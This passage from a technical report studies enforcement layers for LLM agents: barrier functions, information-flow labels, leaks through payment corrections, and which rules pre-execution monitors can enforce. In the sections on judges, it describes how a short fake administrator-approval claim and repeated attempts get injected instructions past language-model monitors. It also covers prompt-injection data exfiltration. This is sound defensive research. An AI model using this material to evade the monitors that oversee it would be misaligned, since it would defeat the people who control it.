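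The result depends on the owner's costs. If a day's delay cost 25% of the invoice instead of 5%, the two part-payments would be cheapest. A squared distance can be used to correct the amounts within one row, but not to compare a smaller payment with a later one.

### What a correction reveals

Corrections can leak secrets. The argument for this is a derivation from Denning's theory of implicit flows, not a published finding about AI agents.

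Suppose the supplier sends an invoice for 3,000 and receives 2,000. It knows that the firm's cap is 10,000 and that γ is 0.5. When the filter cuts a payment, the executed payment p equals γh, so the supplier can calculate

$$h = \frac{p}{\gamma} = \frac{2{,}000}{0.5} = 4{,}000, \qquad \text{spent today} = 10{,}000 - 4{,}000 = 6{,}000$$

The assistant never sent the supplier any figure from the ledger, but the payment revealed one. A payment that passes unchanged also reveals information. If all 3,000 had arrived, the supplier could have inferred that the headroom was at least 6,000, and so that the firm had spent at most 4,000.

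Many owners wouldn't mind a supplier knowing this. But suppose an agent is bidding for a used machine, and the owner's secret maximum is 2,000. The agent proposes a bid of 3,000, and the filter lowers it to 2,000. A seller who suspects that a filter set the bid can infer the most the owner will pay.

*Feasible Region-based Identification Using Duality (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2020) describes a precedent from robotics in which an observer learns a robot's intention instead of its safety limit. Each robot in a team heads for its own goal and uses a CBF-QP to avoid the others. The observer sees the robots' positions and velocities and knows the collision rule and the form of the controller. Each observation rules out some goals, because for those goals the quadratic program would have produced a different motion or a negative multiplier. The region of possible goals never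 grows. In simulations, it converged on the true goal much faster than a standard estimation method did.

Grover and colleagues also find cases in which the exact goal stays hidden. If two independent constraints bind a robot that moves in a plane, they fix its velocity completely, regardless of its goal, so an observer who knows the limits learns less about the proposal. The supplier, by contrast, already knows the proposal because it wrote the invoice, and it learns the limit.

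To account for this, the executed action has to carry more than the proposal's label:

$$\ell_{\text{executed}} = \ell_{\text{proposal}} \sqcup \ell_{x} \sqcup \ell_{\text{limits}}$$

The last two labels belong to the state and to the numbers the filter used, such as the cap, γ and the weights. The layer has to add both labels even if the action passes unchanged. If it added them only after a correction, a low label would reveal that the payment was within the limit. Fenton's shared variable leaks a secret in the same way, because it stays public when nothing writes to it.

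The rule also covers integrity. If the committed money in the firm's margin includes amounts that outsiders claim by email, a stranger could claim a large debt and shrink everyone else's payments. The join makes those payments untrusted, so the policy stops them. Counting only commitments from the ledger is better.

The assistant is another recipient. Telling it that the next step may use up to 1,000 helps it plan but makes its context secret, so it can no longer email outsiders. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses a formal model in which the agent learns whether the monitor allowed its call, and the call's stored result is only "ok" or "fail". This limits the reply to one bit, but that bit is still secret if it depends on the ledger.

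### Coarser limits and refusals

If applied strictly, the confidentiality rule would now block every payment to an outsider, because every payment depends on the secret total. The owner therefore has to declassify the amount of each payment to its payee, and then choose how much that amount should depend on the total.

One remedy is to round the limit down to a few fixed values, say 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. A supplier whose payment is cut to 2,000 then learns only that the exact limit was between 2,000 and 4,000, so the firm had spent between 2,000 and 6,000. With five possible limits, the supplier learns at most 2.3 bits at a time, while an exact total in whole units of currency contains about 13. Rounding down is always safe, but it wastes headroom. With 7,900 left, for example, it lowers the limit from 3,950 to 2,000.

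Paying in full or not at all reveals one bit per invoice. If the firm refuses the 3,000 invoice, the supplier learns that the firm has spent more than 4,000. The supplier loses nothing when the firm refuses an invoice, so it can try again with smaller amounts. If the firm refuses 2,100 and then pays 2,000, the supplier knows that the firm had spent between 5,800 and 6,000. The firm could slow this down by answering each supplier only once a day or by accepting only invoices that match a purchase order.

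Refusing works better for the bid, because the seller never sees a refused bid and the agent can try a lower one. The agent may still learn the maximum from repeated refusals and then bid exactly that, so the refusals must raise the label of its context.

Checking labels first also prevents a refusal under the label policy from revealing anything about the total, because the layer refuses before looking at the total. If outsiders get the same reply after the same delay whichever rule failed, they also can't tell a full budget from a forbidden payment. The owner can still see the real reason.

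Splitting the budget can stop the leak between payees entirely. The firm could allow 5,000 a day for the supplier, 2,000 for the courier and 3,000 for everyone else, which adds up to the cap. Payments to the supplier then depend only on what the supplier has already received, so the supplier learns nothing about the courier from a cut. But money set aside for the courier stays unused on days when the courier sends no invoice.

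The owner could also set an allowance of bits per payee. The layer would count at most one bit for each yes or no. Once the allowance ran out, it would hold all further payments until a fixed time. The remaining allowance is a number, so a barrier function can protect it like any other margin.

### Safety and secrecy in one calculation

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) have already combined barrier functions with a form of secrecy called opacity, in *Secure-by-Construction Synthesis for Control Systems*. A system is opaque if, whenever it passes through a secret state, a run without that secret would have looked the same to an outside observer. In their example, a car must stay on the road and keep its sideways speed below 5 metres per second. An observer who can measure its position to within 0.94 metres must never be certain that it has entered a special lane.

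The controller keeps an imaginary second car in memory as a decoy. One barrier function keeps the real car safe. Another keeps the two cars within 0.94 metres of each other and prevents them from both being in the special lane at once. At every step, the controller chooses an action for each car that satisfies both conditions. Zhong, Liu and colleagues criticise an earlier method that first built a safe controller and then removed the actions that revealed the secret, because the result can be needlessly restrictive.

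This criticism applies when the payment amounts themselves leak information. If the layer first computes the largest safe payment and then blocks it because it reveals too much, it may miss a smaller payment that would have been acceptable. Removing forbidden recipients before correcting the amounts avoids this problem because it rules out no permitted combination.

Opacity also assumes that the observer knows how the car moves but not how the controller works, so the decoy's path has to be physically possible, but not necessarily one the controller could produce. A day with 5,000 spent and a payment of 2,000 is possible for a bank account, so it could serve as a decoy. But the supplier who knows γ can rule it out, because the filter would have paid 2,500 that day.

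### Systems that come close

No one appears to have independently measured any system that combines barrier functions and information-flow labels for language-model agents. The closest published work covers parts of this combination.

*Unsafe Only in Combination* notes that an untrusted message, a private database and a tool that sends data out can each be useful, but together they let an attacker steal data. Its system, CAPSPLIT-IB, represents each dangerous combination as a weighted hyperedge, a link that can join more than two items. When a tool call would complete such a combination, the system looks for the least disruptive change that prevents it. For the invoice assistant, this could mean dropping the email to the stranger while keeping access to the inbox and the ledger.

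The method minimizes a penalty for changes, where a quadratic program would minimize a distance, so it can handle choices that have no distance between them. It is closer to a label policy than to a function h with a limit on how fast h may fall, despite the word "barrier" in its full name. Its developers report that, across tasks from AgentDojo and two other benchmarks, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 27.03% without a defence to 1.18%, or about one in 85.

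In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose an order of checks that resembles the combined procedure. The top layer tests the agent's plan against the user's authority, intentions and policies. The middle layer tests whether the system is certified for its surroundings. The bottom layer corrects motor commands with control barrier functions. Each layer guarantees what the next layer assumes.

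In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms. The top layer would reject a plan that disturbs residents during rest hours. The middle layer blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way and sets a speed limit for a badly lit corridor. The bottom layer limits the force of the robot's arm when it hands over a glass of water.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are needed because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. They concede that a single component could run all three stages internally, so their argument supports three stages of checking but doesn't require three separate layers.

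The paper also gives bounds on the probability that the whole system is safe. If the layers' guarantees hold with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, then

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \ge p_U + p_O + p_F - 2$$

If each of the three layers works 99% of the time, the system is safe at least 97% of the time, regardless of how the failures are related. The paper also gives a tighter bound that adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together, but the printed formula is wrong. Suppose all three layers fail together 10% of the time and never fail otherwise. The system is then safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives 0.7 + 0.3, or 100%. Adding only two of the three pairs would give a valid bound, which here is exactly 90%. The error is largest when one cause makes all the layers fail at once, which Bensalem and colleagues themselves expect if the layers share a language model.

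The proposal has no experiments and no information-flow labels. Its top layer tests the plan before the agent has observed anything, but the invoice assistant encounters the stranger's instructions only when it opens the email. Labels would cover this gap because they follow data that arrives during the work. Bensalem and colleagues leave a similar "provenance layer" to future work on multi-agent systems. It would trace each instruction back to a verified person.

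Among code implementations, ClampAI, a Python library released in 2026 by a developer at the National University of Singapore, comes closest to combining barrier constraints and labels in one check. Its reference monitor offers labels and control barrier functions, and it can repair actions by quadratic programming. Programmers using the library can label a stored field as public, internal, personal or secret, and the monitor blocks actions that would write more sensitive data into a less sensitive field. They can also supply a barrier function h and a number that limits how fast h may fall at each step.

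These labels cover only confidentiality, so they can't mark the stranger's invoice as untrusted and wouldn't stop its payment. They also apply to stored fields, and the documentation describes no label for the model's context, through which secrets can pass from one field to another. The library's eight claimed formal guarantees concern matters such as the budget, declared rules and the log, and none covers labels and barrier functions working together.

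The guarantees also apply only to the effects that the developer declares. If the developer declares that an action deletes one file but its code deletes 100, ClampAI counts one. In its own reported tests, the library caught 89.7% of 39 attack methods, with no false alarms. The other four got past a classification step before the central check could evaluate them. The published speeds are inconsistent. At an average of 0.061 milliseconds per check, a single process could run about 16,400 checks a second in sequence, but the documentation gives 45,600.

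## Which rules a check before execution can enforce

Even a well-built check that runs before an action can't enforce every rule. For example, the firm's owner might want the supplier to receive a confirmation after every payment. When the assistant proposes a payment, the enforcement layer can read the ledger and the labels, but it can't determine whether a confirmation will follow.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

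Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyzes what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and stops it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor sees only the past of a single run, so the rule must apply to each run separately, without comparing it with other runs. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop it, even if a later step would have put things right, because that step might never come. Any run that breaks the rule must also do so after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they are the only rules such a monitor can enforce.

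Noninterference fails the first condition. Whether the ledger influenced an email to a stranger depends on what the assistant would have sent if the ledger had been different, and the monitor cannot observe that other run. Label checks instead enforce a stricter rule about the label of each action. Schneider notes that monitors against leaks generally enforce a rule that implies the absence of leaks but is not equivalent to it. The extra strictness accounts for some of the legitimate work that labels block.

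Enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one. For example, the payment filter with γ = 0.5 also enforces the daily cap. But a stricter rule can block actions that the weaker one allows, and in the extreme case it blocks every action.

However, a monitor can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may have to wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can't prevent the violation by stopping time. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can stop the program before the limit. The firm has the same problem with "the tax instalment goes out by Friday", because refusing actions doesn't send the instalment or stop the deadline from passing.

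### Holding actions back

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can also suppress or insert actions. They required a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule.

The benefit of the extra powers depends on how strictly one interprets transparency. If the monitor must pass each valid action before it looks at the next one, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, the monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can suppress and insert actions. It can enforce more if its output only has to be equivalent to the original. In one of the paper's examples, cable car passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding. When a passenger boards without having shown a ticket, the monitor inserts that step first, which does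 no harm if the passenger shows the ticket again later.

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later extended the theory to programs that may run forever. They proved that edit automata can enforce every reasonable "infinite renewal property", a class that contains all safety properties and some rules that a run can break for a while and then satisfy again.

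The confirmation rule is one of these. An edit automaton holds each payment until the assistant proposes the confirmation, then releases both in order. If the assistant never proposes one, the payment is never made. But an agent usually needs the result of one action before it can propose the next. If the confirmation has to quote the bank's reference number, the assistant can't write it until the payment has gone through, and the automaton won't release the payment until the assistant proposes the confirmation. An agent loop is an interactive program that needs results before it can continue, and Ligatti and colleagues say in their 2003 paper that the strict reading of transparency is usually the right one for such programs.

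### Exact rules for agents

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts this theory to agents that use tools. Ray's gate allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action based on the history of executed actions, the proposal itself and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, called predicates. One predicate might be whether a recipient is on the approved list.

If the answers are always right, a deterministic gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory can recognise the permitted histories. That memory holds a fixed number of values plus counters, including separate counters for each supplier. A daily cap per supplier needs one counter for each supplier and day, and a trusted clock for the date.

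For one half of the proof, a gate can enforce any safety property because it can track the history and block any action that would break the rule. The confirmation rule illustrates the other half, that a transparent gate can't enforce any other kind of rule. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate has to allow it, because a confirmation may still follow and blocking the payment would interfere with a run that might have complied. If the confirmation never comes, the rule is broken and nobody can recall the money. For any rule that isn't a safety property, some endless run breaks the rule even though, after any finite number of steps, the run could still have gone on to comply. A transparent gate must allow each step, so it allows the whole run.

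Letting the gate substitute actions doesn't change this, because a transparent gate also may not replace the payment while the run can still comply. But substitution can make the gate more useful. Suppose the gate wrongly stops 10% of compliant actions, and a safe substitute loses a quarter of the value that a refusal would. The average loss then falls from 10% to 2.5%.

The projection in a quadratic program is a substitution of this kind, so it enforces no rule that a plain refusal couldn't. Projection is therefore worth using only if the actions it substitutes are more useful than a refusal, and the part-payments to the supplier and the courier don't suggest that they are.

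This conclusion depends on Ray's assumption that blocking an action has no outside effect. The assumption fits payments but not a robot rolling towards a wall, which needs a braking command rather than a refusal. For moving machines, then, substituting another action does extend what the layer can enforce, because the world keeps changing after the layer blocks an action. Schneider's monitor couldn't enforce a limit in seconds for the same reason.

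Ray also considers whether a program can tell in advance if a set of rules will ever block anything, which would catch rules that a typo has made useless. No program can do this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. A program can do it if the counters only rise and are compared only with constants, as in caps and quotas, although the calculation can take a long time. The daily cap meets these conditions if it uses a new counter each day instead of resetting the old one.

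### Rules that need judgement

Suppose the firm forbids emailing personal data to anyone who isn't on the approved list. Looking up the recipient is exact, but deciding whether the text contains personal data requires judgment. In Ray's setup, a judge, usually a language model, gives each proposal a risk score, and the gate blocks the proposal if its score reaches a threshold. The gate can stop a compliant action, which is a false block, or let a violation through, which is a miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

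Each miss rate has a lowest achievable false-block rate, and these pairs of rates form the judge's ROC curve. Ray applies a classical result by Neyman and Pearson to show that, for a single decision, no rule using the same information can do better than this curve. Improving on it requires more information, such as where the text came from.

An attacker can get past a judge with a low miss rate by trying repeatedly. If the judge misses 5% of violations, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

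A conformal certificate turns a sample of known violations into a limit on misses. With n examples, a permitted risk δ and a task of H steps, the gate sets its threshold at the k-th lowest of the examples' scores, where

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{(n+1)\,\delta}{H} \right\rfloor$$

Suppose the owner has collected 99 emails that contain personal data and accepts a 5% risk for a single email. Then k is 5. The gate misses a new violation only if its score is below the fifth lowest, which would put it among the five lowest of 100. If the new email comes from the same source as the other 99, each position is equally likely, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%. This holds however the scores are distributed.

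With fewer than 19 examples, k is zero and the gate blocks everything. The certificate is still valid because the gate misses nothing, but the gate is useless. For a task with 20 steps, the owner would need at least 399 examples. Calibrating on whole recorded tasks removes the factor H, but those tasks must resemble future ones. The 5% is also an average over the samples the owner might have collected, so the true miss rate can be higher after an unlucky sample.

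### The judges in practice

Ray tested 23 judges on the 97 user tasks and on 35 attack instructions from AgentDojo. The chance that a random attack scored higher than a random user task ranged from 66% to 86%; guessing would give 50%. The bigger models weren't consistently better, and none was demonstrably better than Gemma-2-9B (81%), which Ray had chosen as the reference.

At a permitted miss rate of 5%, all 23 gates blocked everything, because calibration at that rate needs 19 attacks and Ray used only half of the 35 at a time. At 10%, the gate with Gemma missed about 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks.

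These figures may underestimate judges, because the judges saw only the instructions and not the conversation around them. "Pay this bill" can be a user's request or an attack, depending on who wrote it. In a second test, Ray showed three small models 123 tool calls twice, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, rated the call as riskier in 116 cases when the instruction came from a tool's output. The 3-billion model did so in 15 cases and gave equal scores in the other 108, and the smallest gave equal scores every time. An information-flow label records the instruction's source directly, so the firm doesn't need a judge to determine it.

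Text added to an attack can also make judges miss it. Ray added a 16-token claim of an administrator's prior approval to each of the 35 attacks and kept the threshold at 0.5. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in this test. Gemma's rose from 23% to 80%. Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 29% to 14%, but with so few attacks that could be chance.

A certificate based on ordinary violations doesn't cover such rewriting. If rewriting can raise the miss rate by at most η per step, the limit on the risk for a task of H steps grows from δ to δ + Hη. With δ at 5% and η at 20 percentage points, the limit reaches 100% after five steps. The owner could make up for a small η by calibrating more strictly, but testing some rewrites gives only a lower limit on η. Ray leaves open how to find a reliable upper limit. The spending cap doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't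 depend on the wording of an email.

### When blocking changes the next proposal

The ROC curve describes single decisions that don't affect later ones, but an agent often reacts to a refusal. Suppose one assistant drops a blocked email, while another rewords it and tries again. Without a gate, both produce the same logs, and the judge gives them the same scores. With a gate, the second assistant's retry creates another chance of a miss or a false block. Ray proves that no analysis of scores and ungated logs can tell such systems apart, so telling them apart requires running the agent with the gate in place.

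The best gate may also have to use earlier scores. Ray solved a two-step model in which a retry was a violation 60% of the time after a high-scoring proposal and 2% of the time after a low-scoring one, although the retry got the same score in both cases. With the risk limited to 5%, the best gate that also used the first score blocked an average of 0.55 legitimate proposals per run. The best gate that used only the current score and step blocked 0.86, and the best gate with a fixed threshold blocked 1.14.

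Ray then ran a Qwen2.5-7B agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a gate and with each of two gates. The gates used different thresholds, so the results don't show which judge is better.

| | No gate | Gate with 3B judge | Gate with 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| User tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The gate with the 3B judge stopped most attacks by blocking most of what the agent did. In the workspace setting, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task success from 26% to 16%. The other gate's reduction in attacks wasn't statistically significant. Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge from the first comparison, didn't significantly reduce attacks at any of the three thresholds Ray tried in two of the settings.

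Ray also repeated 389 episodes with and without each gate. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking sometimes diverts an agent into an attack that would otherwise have failed. That is plausible, but chance may explain some of these cases, because the number of successful attacks without any gate also changed, from 45 to 38, when Ray reran the same episodes. The reduction with the 3B judge is too large to be explained by this variation.

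### Sorting the firm's rules

The invoice assistant's rules fall into three groups. "Exactly" assumes that the ledger, the clock and the labels are correct.

| Rule | Enforceable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payments today stay within 10,000 | Exactly | Needs one counter per day |
| No payment from an untrusted context | Exactly | The layer stores the context's label |
| No email after the owner revokes access | Exactly | Needs one stored yes or no |
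| No personal data to unapproved recipients | Up to an error rate | A judge has to read the text |
| No email that commits the firm to a purchase | Up to an error rate | A judge has to read the text |
| A confirmation follows every payment | No | A missing confirmation might still come |
| The tax instalment goes out by Friday | No | Blocking can't make a payment happen |
| The ledger never influences what strangers see | No | Depends on runs that the layer can't see |

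The owner can often replace a rule from the lower rows with a stricter one that the layer can enforce exactly. For example, the rule "No new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed" leaves at most one payment unconfirmed. To protect personal data, the layer could let the assistant send unapproved recipients only fixed texts that the owner has written, but the assistant could then no longer answer a new customer's unusual question.

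## What the system model must get right

An enforcement layer can enforce the firm's daily spending cap exactly, but only if it has accurate figures for what the firm has already spent and for the next payment. A barrier guarantee is a proof about the system model. If the model is wrong, the proof is still valid for the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the firm's actual spending stays within the cap.

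### Effects the model doesn't predict

In the earlier example, with γ = 1 and 4,000 left under the cap, the filter permitted a payment of 4,000. The payment also incurred a 3% fee that the system model omitted, so the total exceeded the cap.

A robust barrier function allows for such errors. A disturbance d is anything that changes an action's effect and that the layer can't predict. The robust condition has to hold for the worst disturbance in a known set D:

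$$\min_{d \in D}\ h(f(x,u,d)) \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\,h(x)$$

Here d is the fee rate, from 0 to 0.03. A payment p can cost up to 1.03p, so the largest payment allowed is 4,000/1.03, or about 3,883. If the service charges no fee, the remaining 117 of the budget is available for a later payment, so allowing for the fee restricts the agent very little. But the guarantee covers only the disturbances in D. If the service raises its fee to 5%, the payment of 3,883 costs 4,077, which exceeds the budget.

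The ledger also has to record each fee. If it records only the payments, it shows 117 left after the first one, and the filter permits a second payment of 113. With fees, the two payments cost 4,116, although each passed the robust check.

Suppose a sloping floor can push the robot towards the wall at x = 1 at up to 0.1 metres per second. The robust condition treats this slope like the earlier conveyor belt, so with α(h) = 2h the speed limit at x = 0.8 drops from 0.4 to 0.3 metres per second. Without this allowance, a robot that always drives at its limit would drift up to 5 centimetres past x = 1, where the filter makes it reverse at 0.1 metres per second, enough to cancel the slope's push. With the allowance, the same robot stops 5 centimetres short of the wall on a level floor.

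On real hardware, model error can make a safety filter fail completely. Knoedler and colleagues modelled a small quadcopter as a point that accelerates exactly as commanded, and placed an obstacle in its path. The quadcopter collided on all six test trajectories when the filter did not account for error in this model, but never collided with a robust version that treated the mismatch as a disturbance.

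With only six trajectories, the robust filter's true collision rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. The filter tests 64 sampled disturbance paths in each cycle, which doesn't prove safety against all possible paths. The plain filter also avoided the obstacle when α was small enough, but finding the right value would have taken trial and error. In simulations of a small racing car, most of the benefit came from having any filter. The crash rate was 80% without one, 12% with the plain filter and 9% with the robust one.

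### A state that is wrong or out of date

If the robot's sensor reads 0.8 but can be off by 5 centimetres, the robot may really be at 0.85, where the speed limit is 0.3. The cautious remedy in Or's review is to authorise an action only if it is safe in every state consistent with the evidence. The allowances for sensor error and the sloping floor add up, so the limit at a reading of 0.8 becomes 2 × 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.2, half the original limit.

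Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, derive one condition that covers both bounded disturbances and bounded measurement errors. In simulation, a wheeled robot stayed within its limits under this condition. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, collect similar constructions for other practical problems. All of these methods need an error bound from another source. Or points out that a barrier function doesn't determine whether the state estimate is valid. If someone leaves a pallet in an aisle after the robot last updated its map, the error is the size of the pallet rather than 5 centimetres. A separate check on the map's age would have to catch that.

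Software state also goes out of date, even when every reading is exact. Suppose two of the firm's agents read a headroom of 4,000 at the same moment, and each then pays 3,000. Either payment alone would be within the cap, but together they put the firm 2,000 over it.

An atomic reservation prevents this by checking the headroom and setting the money aside in one step that no other process can interrupt. The first agent reserves 3,090, including the possible fee. That leaves 910, so the layer refuses the second agent's payment.

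Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this with three agents that called a Claude model at the same time and shared a budget of 60 units. Each agent checked the budget before its call and recorded its usage afterwards. Each call used 23 units, so all three agents passed the check and used 69 in total. This happened in all 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation before each call, no trial exceeded the budget. Khan notes that the trials were almost identical, so they show how the overrun happens but not how often it occurs in practice.

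Reservations can leave money idle. Each agent in Khan's test had to reserve 31 units because nobody knows the exact cost of a call in advance. Only one of the three could make its call, although two calls would have cost 46 units in total. Khan's default estimator typically reserves four to six times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens brings the reservation close to the actual cost but adds about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. A payment's amount is known beforehand, so the firm needs to reserve only a little extra. But if the bank doesn't confirm whether a payment went through, the layer must keep the reservation until the outcome is known.

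The same gap can open within a single agent. The assistant may check a supplier's bank details at 10:00 and pay at 10:02, after someone has changed them at 10:01. For such cases, *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes rewriting prompts, using a monitor to stop the agent when it makes a risky pair of calls, and fusing the two calls into one. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, the three remedies together reduced the share of runs with this flaw from 12% to 8%. The monitor relies on GPT-4o to mark the risky pairs in advance, so it can't stop a pair that GPT-4o overlooked.

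A lock is more reliable, but the layer can lock only data it controls, such as the firm's budget, and not someone else's web page. A page can change between an agent's plan and its action, and the review cites a follow-up study that found the same race in ten open-source browser agents.

### The time between checks

The robot satisfies the barrier condition when it is checked at x = 0.8. If it then drives at its limit of 0.4 metres per second and the next check comes 0.6 seconds later, it will already be at x = 1.04, past the wall.

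To find the longest safe interval, let α(h) = ah and let the robot drive at its limit, u = ah, for T seconds. The margin at the next check is

$$h_{\text{next}} = h - ahT = (1-aT)\,h$$

This is nonnegative only if aT ≤ 1. With a = 2, T can be at most half a second, as in the earlier example. The product aT corresponds to γ in the discrete condition. If a slower computer can check only every two seconds, a can be at most 0.5, and the speed limit at x = 0.8 falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

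The rule is this simple because the margin falls in a straight line while the robot holds its speed. For a robot that turns or accelerates, the loss can speed up between checks. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, add an allowance for this:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \;\ge\; -\frac{\gamma}{T}\,h + \frac{T}{2}\,\eta, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

The layer tests this condition only at the checks. η bounds how quickly dh/dt can fall between checks. For the robot at constant speed, η is zero and the condition reduces to the rule above.

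The allowance closes off a strip of safe floor around the obstacle, and its width depends heavily on the proof. Breeden and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot steering around an obstacle of radius 10, with a check every 0.1 seconds. An earlier method needed a strip about 10⁴² units wide, which would have left the robot no room to move. Their refinement of that method reduced the width to 0.54, and the condition above reduced it to 0.013. Checking ten times as often made the 0.54 strip ten times narrower and the 0.013 strip a hundred times narrower. Only the robot with the narrowest strip got through a corridor 0.3 units wide.

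*Zero-order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* uses a margin proportional to the time between checks, and its guarantee holds between checks as well as at them. A designer can instead accept a small violation of the limit. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that if the errors from holding a command are small enough, the system never leaves a slightly enlarged safe set. This is useful if the designer has set the limit a few centimetres before the real wall.

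### Actions that turn out to be unavailable

The braking-distance function was based on brakes that can slow the robot by 0.5 metres per second each second, which is enough to stop it before the wall from x = 0.8 at a speed of 0.4. If the floor is wet and the brakes can slow it by only 0.3, the robot needs 0.27 metres to stop but has only 0.2, so it hits the wall even though the filter applied full braking in time for the assumed brakes.

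The remedy is to build h with the weakest braking that can occur. The robot must then approach more slowly, even on dry floors. With 0.2 metres left, it can move at no more than 0.35 metres per second, instead of 0.45.

Tools also have limits. In the earlier example, a current account holding 1,500 needs a transfer from savings to cover a debit of 800 and stay above 1,000. If the bank limits such transfers to 200 a day, the balance will fall to 900 whatever the assistant does.

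The strongest available action must be more than just sufficient, because sampling reduces its effect. Breeden and colleagues prove that a permitted action exists at every check if the actuators have some spare capacity in every state and the checks come often enough. With less spare capacity, the checks may have to come more often. A backup policy must also account for sampling, so *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) computes the safe set for a backup controller that updates its command only at intervals, as it would on a real machine.

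### A start outside the safe set

Forward invariance keeps a system safe only if it starts in the safe set. Suppose the enforcement layer restarts during the day and sets today's total to zero, although the firm has already spent 7,000. The layer then permits up to another 10,000, so the day can end at 17,000. Even though every later update is correct, the recorded total stays 7,000 too low.

The layer should therefore read the total and any outstanding reservations from a permanent record before it allows the first payment. While the record is unavailable, the firm can't pay anyone.

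A rule change also gives the system a new starting state. If the owner lowers the cap from 10,000 to 6,000 after the firm has spent 7,000, the margin becomes −1,000. With γ = 0.5, the barrier condition requires a margin of at least −500 after the next step. The robot can meet such a condition by backing away from the wall, but the assistant can't take back payments, so the margin stays at −1,000 even if it does nothing. The layer needs a separate rule for this case, such as refusing all payments until midnight.

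### Harm outside the tracked state

Suppose the firm requires approval for any payment above 5,000, and the layer checks only the current payment. Five transfers of 4,800 to the same account would all pass, and 24,000 would leave the firm without approval. Marín and Chaudhary (2026) use five such transfers in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* to show how harmless steps can add up to fraud. Adding a 30-day total for each payee to the state lets the layer catch these transfers, but payments to regular suppliers will then need approval more often.

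Delegation and subscriptions can also hide spending. If the assistant asks an outside agency to buy advertising on credit, the firm may owe 6,000 even though today's total hasn't changed. A one-year subscription at 900 a month adds only 900 to today's total but commits the firm to 10,800. The layer could count the full commitment at signing, but only if the assistant signs through a tool that reports the contract's length and price.

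Tracking a proxy for the harm can be almost as bad as tracking nothing. Khan tested agent frameworks that limit the number of steps or turns, a limit some operators use to control costs. Because steps vary in cost, spending reached up to 1,395% of the intended budget in a task where the agent kept retrying.

Baheri and Wei's Tη/2 bound quantifies the effect of omitting a variable only if someone can estimate how much that variable matters, which is impossible for a variable nobody has thought of.

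### What remains of the guarantee

With a robust barrier, safety is certain as long as the disturbance stays within its bound and the other assumptions hold. The payment of 3,883 can't exceed the cap if the fee is at most 3%. A wider bound covers more situations but permits fewer actions. Some disturbances, such as gusts of wind, have no firm maximum.

A stochastic barrier describes the disturbance with probabilities instead. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a short counterexample to the claim in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) that a condition much like the ordinary barrier condition keeps a randomly disturbed system safe forever with probability 1. At least five other papers had used the false claim by then.

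Their example is a point whose position x moves at random along a line with no average drift, known as Brownian motion. The safe set is everything from zero upwards, so h = x. The supposed safety condition requires only that the average drift be at least −h. Zero drift satisfies this everywhere in the safe set, but the point can still move below zero. If it starts at 1 and its variance grows by 1 per second, it has a 32% chance of going below zero within one second and a 92% chance within 100 seconds.

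The proof divided time into the periods between successive crossings of a level and showed that the claim held in each. But a random path that touches a level crosses it infinitely often in an instant, so these periods all shrink to that moment and the proof doesn't cover the time after it.

So and colleagues also give a corrected condition, which requires an average push back into the safe set of about σ²/h close to the boundary, where σ is the noise strength and h is the margin. If noise typically moves the robot 10 centimetres in a second, the push has to be 1 metre per second at a margin of 1 centimetre, and 10 metres per second at 1 millimetre. No motor can supply the required push as the margin shrinks to zero. Even a push that grows without limit can fail if it grows too slowly; with constant noise, a push proportional to 1/√h still leaves some chance of crossing the boundary.

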